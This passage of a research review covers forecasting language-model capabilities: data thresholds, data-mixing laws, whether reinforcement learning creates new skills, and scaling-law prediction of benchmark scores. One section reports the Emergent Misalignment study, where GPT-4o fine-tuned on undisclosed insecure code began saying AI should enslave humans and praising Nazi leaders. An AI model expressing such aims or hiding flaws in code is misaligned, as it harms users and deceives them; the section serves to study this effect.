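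Real datasets should behave less abruptly. Wikipedia contains many kinds of facts and ideas, and each may have its own threshold, so the total could rise smoothly. But forecasters often care about one skill, and Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line, using worked examples inside a large collection of mathematical web pages. If a small model doesn't benefit from new data, that is therefore poor evidence about whether a larger one would.

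### Data that make a model learn from its prompt

How training data are arranged can matter as much as their subject. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of labelled pictures of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence ended with a character for the network to label. The network could either memorise the label of every character or copy the label of a matching character earlier in the sequence. Only the second method works on characters that were not in the training data.

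The networks memorised the characters when those in each sequence were chosen at random, but learned to use the earlier examples when the same character tended to occur several times within a sequence, as an unusual name does in a news story. Having many different characters, most of them rare, also encouraged the networks to use the examples, presumably because memorising a rare character is seldom useful. In most settings, networks that became good at one method were poor at the other. They became good at both when character frequencies followed a power law much like that of words in natural language.

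This offers one explanation of why GPT-3 learned from examples in its prompt without being trained specifically to do so. It also fits Aoyama and colleagues' later finding that induction heads form only when repetition is frequent and reliable enough. The experiment used small networks and pictures, so it doesn't show how much repetition a large language model needs. But it gives forecasters something they rarely have, a property of a new dataset that they can measure before training on it.

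### A narrow dataset with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can have unexpectedly broad effects, as Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all about code, in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi leaders. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, so the 20% is not an estimate of how the model behaves in general.

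A model fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did one fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The class dataset contained the same flawed programs as the original insecure-code dataset, so the code cannot fully explain the change. The apparent intention behind the code made the difference. A forecaster who had looked only at what the assistant wrote could not have told these two datasets apart.

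The work later appeared in *Nature* (2026) as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases, depending on the model. So the effect is not limited to GPT-4o, though its strength varies a good deal.

Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results very surprising. This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many would say they had expected the results. But the experiments were already finished, and the respondents rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can score their answers as forecasts. The team itself had found the effect by accident.

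Emergent misalignment is a change in behaviour, not a capability jump. GPT-4o could already write insecure code and hostile speeches if a user found the right prompt, and fine-tuning changed what it tended to do when nobody asked for either. But it poses a similar problem for forecasters, because the fine-tuning examples rewarded a pattern that the developers hadn't named, perhaps something like "be an assistant that harms its user", and that pattern affected answers on other subjects.

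### How far small trials help

Developers don't usually guess what a dataset will do. They train small models on it and compare. One approach tries to find the best proportions of several sources. *Data Mixing Laws*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), proposes a formula for the loss on one kind of text, such as code:

loss = c + k × exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are each source's share of the mixture. The constants t₁, t₂ and so on measure how much each source raises or lowers the loss, and researchers fit them, along with c and k, to small runs with different mixtures. Ye and colleagues used the law to choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters. They would have had to train about 48% longer with the standard mixture to reach the same performance.

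Zhao and colleagues describe two related methods. RegMix trains many small models on different data mixtures and fits a regression that predicts how well untried mixtures will perform. DoReMi trains a small model to set the weight of each data source without reference to any particular task.

All these methods can suggest proportions that nobody has tried, but only of sources that the small models have trained on. The constant for a new source is unknown until someone has trained a model on it. The exponential formula also assumes that a helpful source has its greatest effect per token when its share is close to zero, but Gu and colleagues' biographies had no effect at small shares and a rapidly increasing effect at larger ones. Even an accurate formula for loss may not predict task performance, because, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, changing the mixture changes how well a model with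 a given loss performs on tasks.

*DataDecide* (2025) directly tested how often small trials identify the better dataset. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues took 25 versions of well-known training collections, which differed in their sources and in how strictly they were filtered. On each, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. They then compared each pair of datasets by the models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, and checked whether the smaller models' results gave the same order as the largest models' results.

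Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of the 300 pairs. About 60 choices were wrong, compared with 150 expected from a coin toss. Each trial took roughly 2% of the compute of a full run. This is useful to a developer, especially if many of the mistakes involved nearly equal datasets. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes and extrapolating, and none gave better choices for the same compute.

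The success rate varied by test. Results from very small models predicted the ranking on an easy science exam, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, results from even fairly large models predicted it little better than chance. On two programming tests, the small models' accuracy did not help predict the ranking, but when Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead, they could order about 80% of pairs correctly. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

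Choosing the better of two datasets is much easier than forecasting what a model will be able to do. A small trial can correctly favour dataset A over dataset B without showing whether A will add one point or twenty, or whether a larger model will gain some ability that neither small model has. Most of the 25 datasets consisted largely of filtered web pages, and Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that future datasets may not follow the same pattern. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well trials would work for an entirely new kind of data.

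A developer would need a different sort of trial for that. If Gu and colleagues' threshold formula holds more widely, she could imitate a larger model by training a small one on a mixture with a larger share of the new material. A model with a tenth of the capacity would need to see that material about 14 times as often, so a planned share of 1% would become 14% in the trial. She could repeat this at several model sizes and shares to see where learning begins. However, the factor of 14 comes from experiments with invented biographies, and it might not hold for a skill that needs many steps.

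Such a trial also requires the developer to have the data already and to know which ability to test. The insecure-code experiment was small and cheap, and any developer could have run it, but most would have tested the model on programming and would not have prompted it for opinions about humans.

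## Does reinforcement learning create new capabilities or bring out old ones?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning (RL) adds to a base model. Some think RL only makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Others think it can teach the model to do things the base model couldn't do at all.

If RL only amplifies abilities the base model already has, a forecaster could set an upper limit on what the trained model will be able to do before RL begins. She could give the base model hundreds of tries at each problem and treat the problems it never solves as out of reach. If RL can create new capabilities, this test would miss them, and they are the ones most likely to surprise her.

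### How a model learns from its own attempts

The debate is mostly about tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward.

In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model attempts each task several times, and every attempt gets a score relative to the others:

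advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If the model gets two of eight attempts right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every attempt has the average score, so the algorithm sets every advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

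RL tasks are an unusual kind of training data because the developer supplies questions and a checker, but the model writes the text it learns from. The value of a dataset therefore depends on what the model can already do. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 12,000 mathematics problems. Within 50 training steps, it solved more than half of them on every attempt. That share later settled at about 75%, leaving roughly 3,000 problems it could still learn from.

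### What many attempts reveal

Suppose a model has a probability q of solving a problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a model finds a solution in 1 of every 100 attempts on average, it has about a 92% chance of finding it at least once in 256 attempts. That chance drops to 23% if the model finds the solution once in 1,000 attempts, and to 0.3% if it finds it once in 100,000. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average of this chance over all its problems, where k is the number of attempts.

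*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

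An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Out of 100 problems, a base model solves each of 80 in 10% of its attempts and never solves the other 20. After RL, it solves each of 60 problems in 90% of its attempts but can no longer solve 20 that the base model could. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 8% and the RL version 54%. With 256 attempts, the base model scores 80% and the RL version 60%. Yue and colleagues saw the same trade-off within a single training run, where accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

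With so many attempts, a model could reach some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on GSM8K's hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They got similar curves on programming tasks, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing. For two competition problems, they also calculated how likely the base model was to write the RL model's solutions, and found that it was quite likely.

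Other kinds of post-training can raise the ceiling. In distillation, a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, and Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its base model regardless of the number of attempts. A forecaster who estimated the ceiling by sampling the base model would have set it too low if the developer then used distillation.

Even for RL, the ceiling set by the base model depends on the number of attempts. Given enough attempts, a program that picked tokens at random would write a correct proof, so the claim that "the base model can already do it" is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. The ceiling also poorly predicts the trained model's score. For each of six RL algorithms, the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues left open whether much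 longer RL training could take a model beyond what its base model can do.

### Teaching a model to combine

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object that such tests mostly use problems the base model can already solve within a reasonable number of attempts, which gives it little incentive to learn anything new during RL. To create tasks that no model could have seen in its training text, they invented 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by reordering it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

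The researchers first taught all 25 functions to a model with 8 billion parameters, one at a time. They then trained it with RL on problems that apply two functions in a row, rewarding only the correct final string. The training problems used some of the functions and the test problems used the others, so the model had never practised the tested combinations.

Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although training never included chains longer than two. RL on single functions alone raised accuracy on those functions to around 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. If errors on each function were independent, accuracy on pairs would have been about 81%.

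The training method also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems, it reached only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. After RL, the scores were 64% and 27%. RL also greatly increased pass@k on hard chains that the starting model almost never solved, even with many attempts. This is good evidence against a fixed ceiling, at least for combinations of known skills.

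The order in which models learn to combine skills depends on the structure of the combination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With RL, models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and to write expressions with structures they had not seen. They mastered shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, lopsided ones such as a − (b × (c + d)). They remained unreliable on expressions with most of the operations on the right-hand side, even when they were reliable on others of the same depth. A forecast based only on the number of operations would have missed these differences.

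In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested what a model needs to know before RL. They invented biographies and asked questions that required both the model's memory and a text in the prompt. For example, a text might name a newspaper's new chief editor, while the model had to remember who her business partner was and what he did for a living.

One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the two skills separately, and others learned from small samples of the combined questions. All had similar scores on combined questions before RL. With RL, the copy that had learned both skills nearly doubled its score, while those trained on combined questions hardly improved. Copies that had learned only one of the skills gained much less than the copy that had learned both. Two models with the same score before RL can therefore gain very different amounts from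 it.

Cheng and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after RL. For the copy trained on separate skills, the gap between the two scores remained at 512 attempts. For a copy trained directly on combined questions, the gap closed by 32 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL creates new abilities when the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies existing ones. But the copy trained on separate skills already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly before RL, depending on how unfamiliar the questions were, so RL had plenty of correct answers to reward.

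### Harder problems made from easy ones

Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to real mathematics problems and models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. They linked two problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. For example, if the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains a 1, they call the first answer X, replace the 1 with Y, and state that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve both problems, but the checker grades only the last answer.

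They compared RL on these pairs with RL on the original problems, and tested both on chains of three. For the smallest model, accuracy was 69% after RL on pairs and 40% after RL on the original problems. For the largest, it was 78% and 58%. Linking the problems was essential. When Xu and colleagues put two unlinked problems in one prompt, the average score on standard benchmarks fell below that of ordinary RL. When they linked the problems but supplied the intermediate value, the benefit disappeared.

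These scores are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the chains with enough tries. The gain on standard benchmarks was largest for the 30-billion-parameter model, at 10.5 points, but size may not be the reason. Ordinary RL had worked unusually badly on this model, leaving it well behind the 14-billion-parameter model, so it had more room to improve.

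Training only on chains of three problems gave the smallest model slightly lower scores than training only on pairs. But when Xu and colleagues trained it on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three, its average score rose from 28.1% to 34.4% and then to 36.4%.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, explain why training on progressively longer chains of problems can work. They chained school math problems from GSM8K and started with a model that solved 83% of the individual problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 69% of pairs, but it solved 35%. It solved less than 4% of chains of five, so most attempts earned no reward, and RL on those chains alone did not improve its results on long chains. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 7% to 16%, which gave the next stage more successes to reward. After all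 five stages, accuracy on chains of five was 10%.

A ceiling on capabilities estimated from the base model may be too low. If each stage of training brings slightly harder tasks within reach, the model at the start of the last stage can do things that the base model almost never did. Motwani and colleagues' final model stayed ahead of the models from their other training methods even with 128 attempts per problem.

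### Why mastering the parts was not enough

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that it makes no sense to ask whether RL creates capabilities without saying what the base model can already do. Qu proposes measuring two properties before RL starts:

- **Component skills:** how reliably the model performs each step of a solution when someone tells it which step to do and gives it the right input. The score is that of the weakest step.
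- **Complete solutions:** how often the model produces a whole correct solution within the largest affordable number of attempts, measured by pass@k.

If a model scores high on both the component tests and the whole task, Qu expects RL to amplify abilities it already has. If the model has the component skills but almost never produces a complete solution, it has trouble combining them, which RL may or may not fix. If both scores are low, the developer probably has to teach the missing skills another way before using RL. A model that solves the whole task but fails the component tests is most likely using a method the tester didn't think of.

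To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The model had to carry out two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and earned a reward only if every step was right.

Qu gave three small models different amounts of preparation and then the same RL training. The table shows their accuracy on a single attempt before and after RL.

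| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after | Gemma-3-1B, before and after | Qwen2.5-1.5B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, separately | 0%, 0% | 0%, 48% | 0%, 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6%, 45% | 55%, 98% | 5%, 31% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75%, 99% | 96%, 99% | 19%, 87% |
| Moving digits only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3%, 17% | 0.1%, 23% | 0.5%, 40% |

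In the first row, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none combined them correctly in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems. Two of the models learned nothing from RL. Without a correct attempt there was no reward, so the algorithm had no information about which attempts were closer to the answer.

Gemma looked the same as the other two models on the test before RL but improved greatly. Qu checked the training problems and found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start improving. A forecaster who relied on the test problems would have predicted the same outcome for all three models and been wrong about Gemma.

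The last row fits poorly with the other measurement, because RL improved these models considerably even though they had seen the adding operation only inside combinations and almost always failed when asked to do it alone. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that testing component skills improves a prediction based on complete solutions. But a developer could use a component test to learn what kind of preparation might help.

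Other experiments suggest that RL needs some successful combinations to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL improved a model on problems with three to five parts only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% with direct RL. Fine-tuning on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, with half the training tokens of the direct attempt.

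*Select and Improve* notes a tension with Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without such preparation. Qu's results suggest this was likely possible because Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of only two functions. Their model probably solved some of these from the start, which would have given RL correct solutions to reward.

The choice of RL tasks also matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models usually failed on problems that required combining two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same with operations on data structures, such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Training on single operations hardly helped with mixed sequences, while training on sequences improved performance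 on both. If a developer announces a large set of new RL tasks, a forecaster should therefore ask whether the tasks require several skills at once.

### Can a short run predict a long one?

Instead of sampling the base model, a developer could start RL, plot the score against compute and extend the curve. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes a formula for this that Khatri and colleagues proposed in 2025:

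R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the amount of RL compute that takes the model halfway from R₀ to A. B sets how steeply the score rises. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

It is hard to find the ceiling from the early part of the curve. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the formula is approximately

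R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives almost the same result. Take a model that starts at 20%, with B = 1. If the ceiling is 60% and the midpoint is at 100 units of compute, the score after 10 units is 23.6%. If the ceiling is 100% and the midpoint is at 200 units, it is 23.8%. No realistic test could tell these apart. After 1,000 units, the scores would be 56% and 87%.

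*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) ran into this problem because most of its RL runs ended well before the curve flattened. It instead reports a more modest kind of prediction, for scores after a fixed amount of RL. Across its models, a lower loss before RL went with a higher score afterward, and the correlation strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as the amount of RL increased. The loss predicted these scores better than it predicted scores before RL. This is encouraging for forecasters, but the relationship may shift if the training text changes, as it did in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparisons of models without RL.

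*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model and extended them to step 350. One curve had a ceiling, and the other rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed training well, so a good fit over this range is not evidence that a ceiling exists or that it lies at a particular level.

Much longer extrapolations have worked in games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for runs with up to 100 times more compute in two game environments. Elo ratings, which compare players by their results against one another, were much more predictable than average points. Each network was learning one game, and none were language models. A forecast for a general-purpose model also has to cover tasks outside its RL training.

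### How far the results reach

Most language models in these comparisons of RL methods have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Many of the tasks are artificial, so researchers know exactly which skills a model has and which combinations it has seen. They rarely know this for real problems, many of which also have several quite different solutions.

A ceiling measured on the base model could be too low for frontier training. A developer with more compute can make far more attempts in training than an evaluator makes in testing. Each of Qu's models made 9,600 attempts at the test problems. If that many independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, and at that rate a training run with a million attempts would contain about 300 successes. Developers can also make success more common by adding easier tasks, worked examples or solutions from a stronger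 model.

Sampling also takes a lot of time for the tasks that matter most. If one attempt at a long programming project takes an hour, 256 attempts at each of 100 projects take 25,600 hours. An evaluator would probably have to make fewer attempts and miss some of the rarer solutions. She could learn more from those attempts by giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and seeing whether it can finish, as Qu suggests. A large improvement would indicate that the model can do the later steps but has trouble reaching them by itself.

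The effects of RL can also spread to tasks outside training, though they are usually weaker there. Compared with ordinary RL, training on Xu and colleagues' linked problems raised average mathematics scores by 3.6 to 14.3 points, depending on the model, but raised scores on two broader tests by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. Motwani and colleagues trained models only on chains of school problems, and accuracy on harder mathematics benchmarks rose to as much as twice its earlier level. In a small trial, He and colleagues found early signs that practice on combined tasks also matters when models use external software tools.

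After Yuan and colleagues trained a model with RL on string functions, it solved 35% of Countdown puzzles that required three steps, although it had never trained on combined Countdown problems. It did need to know the basic Countdown skills beforehand. If larger models behave the same way, RL on mathematics or programming could teach a model to combine skills it already has in another field, where the developer has set no training tasks and may not think to test.

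## How well do small models predict the scores of large ones?

A developer can estimate a large model's test score by training a series of small models and extending the trend. Scores plotted directly against model size or compute tend to be noisy, so forecasters usually make the prediction in two steps. First, they use a scaling law (the loss curve) to predict the large model's loss from its compute. Then they predict its score from that loss, using a second curve (the score curve) fitted to models whose losses and scores they already know.

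The method relies on Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal losses get about equal scores, so the small models and the large one have to be trained on the same data.

### Forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known forecasts come from the developers of large models. OpenAI wanted one because a sense of a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment" (quoted in Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*).

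In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described forecasting how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. The forecast bridged a thousandfold gap in compute. OpenAI skipped the loss on general text and fitted a power law to the problems themselves:

average of −log(pass rate) = a × C^−k

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is compute, and a and k are fitted constants. The forecast was accurate for most of the problems it covered, but these were only the problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm.

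OpenAI also said that some capabilities were still hard to predict. Its example was a test called hindsight neglect, which describes a bet and asks whether taking it was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds, not on whether the person won. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew, so extending the curve would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

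In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used both curves to forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. It predicted the model's loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss into a score. To fit the score curve, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models trained for the purpose. The forecast spanned about four orders of magnitude in compute and was slightly too low.

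These are real successes, but developers choose which forecasts to publish. Studies that report many tasks at once give a better idea of how often the method works.

### An accurate average

For *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public text collections. They first tested the loss curve under realistic conditions. Developers often train a small model on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Gadre and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter, and a 6.9-billion-parameter one on 138 billion tokens. They predicted both losses to within 0.7%, using experiments that took about a three-hundredth of the compute.

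For the score curve, they proposed

error rate = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss)

where ε is the error rate that very weak models approach, and k and γ are fitted constants. Suppose, for illustration, that ε = 0.75, k = 4 and γ = 1. A model with a loss of 3.0 then gets 55% of the questions wrong, one with a loss of 2.7 gets 48% wrong, and one with a loss of 2.4 gets 39% wrong. If the forecaster's loss of 2.4 is off by 0.7%, her error rate will be off by only about 0.6 percentage points. With numbers like these, nearly all the risk lies in the score curve.

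Gadre and colleagues' results for the larger model are consistent with this. The table shows the difference between the predicted and true error rates, as a percentage of the true rate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

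In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. If a model's true error rate were 40%, a forecast that was off by 80% would be either 72% or 8%. A developer could not base plans on a forecast that inaccurate, although the average over the 17 tasks was almost exactly right.

Averages are easier to forecast because some of the errors cancel. If a forecaster is off by about 10 percentage points on each of 17 tasks, in random directions, her average will typically be off by about 2.4 points. An error of 0.05% is much smaller than cancellation alone would explain, so luck probably contributed. That error rose to 10.6% when Gadre and colleagues removed a single model from the score curve, one with 1.4 billion parameters that accounted for about nine tenths of the compute in the series. Weak models all lie on the flat part of the score curve, so a forecaster needs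 at least one fairly strong model to see where the curve bends. Meta had the Llama 2 models for this.

### The same models, task by task

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues went back to Gadre and colleagues' results and looked at 46 tasks one at a time. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved along a smooth curve that a forecaster could have extended. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

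- **Inverse:** larger models do worse.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction as the models improve.
- **Noisy:** there is a trend, but the points are too scattered to extend it.
- **Trendless:** the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays flat and then climbs steeply along an S-shaped curve.

The two papers draw conclusions that sound opposed from the same models because they address different questions. Gadre and colleagues predicted an average and said that individual tasks were much harder to predict. They also chose their 17 tasks by requiring that at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by 10 percentage points. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it excludes tasks on which only larger models succeed, where a jump is most likely.

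Their choice of tasks doesn't fully explain their accuracy, since they could also predict the average over all 46 to within 3%. But a forecast of the average score, like a forecast of the loss, can be accurate even if it misses a jump in one capability. If the score on one task rises from 25% to 75% and the other 45 behave as expected, the average rises by only about one point.

The 39% figure shouldn't be treated as a constant either. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' data and Magnusson and colleagues' data, and found that the same task could behave differently in the two. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, was nonmonotonic in the Gadre data but followed a clean curve in the Magnusson data, which used different prompts and a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, the trend was visible only in the Gadre data, because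 those models covered a wider range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore become predictable with a better test or a wider range of models.

Even the choice of text on which to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two groups scored the same at equal loss on C4, but the C4 models looked much better when loss was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4 and worse when it was measured on code. The likely reason is that C4 contains very little code, so a C4 model has to be stronger overall to match a RedPajama model's loss on code.

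### The wrong answers also move

Part of the difficulty comes from how multiple-choice tests are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation step by step. A researcher takes the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could have written, divides it by the total probability of the listed options, and counts the question as right if the correct option has the largest share.

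To find where predictability is lost, one study measured how strongly different scores on each question correlated with compute, using five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Only about 40% did when that probability was first divided by the total probability of all the options. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, though continuous, didn't restore it, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

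An invented question with four options shows what happens:

| | Correct option | Tempting wrong option | Each of the other two | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 1% | 40% | right |
| Larger model | 5% | 6% | 1% | 38% | wrong |

The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.9 to 3.0, as a scaling law might predict. But the larger model is also better at recognizing why someone would give the tempting answer, and it gets wrong a question that the smaller model got right. Even a forecaster who had predicted the correct answer's probability perfectly would have expected the score to rise.

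Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because a model gets a question wrong if any one wrong option becomes more probable than the correct one. The average probability of the wrong options is a poor guide to how often that happens. They suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option separately for every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. They leave open whether anyone could extend such trends accurately.

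This explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests. A HumanEval problem has no tempting wrong answers listed, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. That may be one reason OpenAI's forecast went well.

### Using models that already exist

Training a series of models is expensive, and a series from one developer shows only how that developer's models improve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models instead. Comparing models across families is difficult because their data and training methods differ, so they gain different amounts from the same compute.

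The method assumes that a few underlying numbers can summarise a model's scores on many benchmarks, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the capabilities those numbers represent. If family A needs three times as much compute as family B to reach the same level, a forecaster can treat each model in A as a model in B with a third of the compute. The forecaster can then fit one curve to all the models, with many more data points than any single family could supply.

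On this basis, Ruan reports that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve and that small models are enough to predict them. The same approach used scores on simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 and similar models would do on agent tasks, which require a series of actions. It also predicted how much models gain from prompting methods such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was already public at the time, so the GPT-4 prediction was a test on withheld results, not a forecast made before the model existed.

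Lourie and colleagues classed S-shaped curves as irregular because they are so hard to extend. A hundred models from many developers can make this easier, partly because they are more likely to include some on the slope of the S, while a single series of small models may lie entirely on the flat part. Scores on other benchmarks also help to place each model on the curve, but only if they mean the same thing for every model. If developers have trained a model on material resembling popular tests, as Yu and colleagues suspected of several chatbots, its scores will overstate how well it does on new tasks.

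### How much tuning a loss curve needs

Even the loss curve is harder to estimate accurately than its smooth shape suggests. Developers must choose settings such as the learning rate and batch size before training a model, and bad choices raise the loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues asked how many combinations of settings a researcher must try at each model size before a scaling law appears. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million.

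With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the law could not be estimated reliably. It was clear but imprecise with 64, and became accurate only with 256. Common practice is to try a small grid of settings, which may explain why other researchers had concluded that scaling laws built from very small models are unreliable.

Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. Four random tries have a 28% chance of including one that good, and sixteen have a 73% chance. At 134 million parameters the share was 28.1%, so four tries are enough for a 73% chance. The extra tuning is practical because small runs use so little compute. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters uses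 as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Even with careful tuning, a forecaster can't extend the curve indefinitely. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs per size. The fitted curves agreed near the data and then drifted apart, because the samples gave very different values for the loss floor. Uncertainty about the floor can also change which network design a forecaster would choose. When they compared two designs, one was better at every size they explored. The other appeared to overtake it at larger sizes if they let each design have its own floor, but not if they assumed a common one.

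The accurate scaling law predicted loss. A developer can use it to choose between designs trained on the same data, but not to predict what the better one will be able to do.

### Language models as forecasters

Experienced engineers often look at the beginning of a training run and guess how it will end. In late 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*) tested whether a language model could do the same. They collected 682 public training runs and showed forecasters the first 20% of each, along with its settings, a description and parts of its code. The forecasters then had to predict the rest of the curve.

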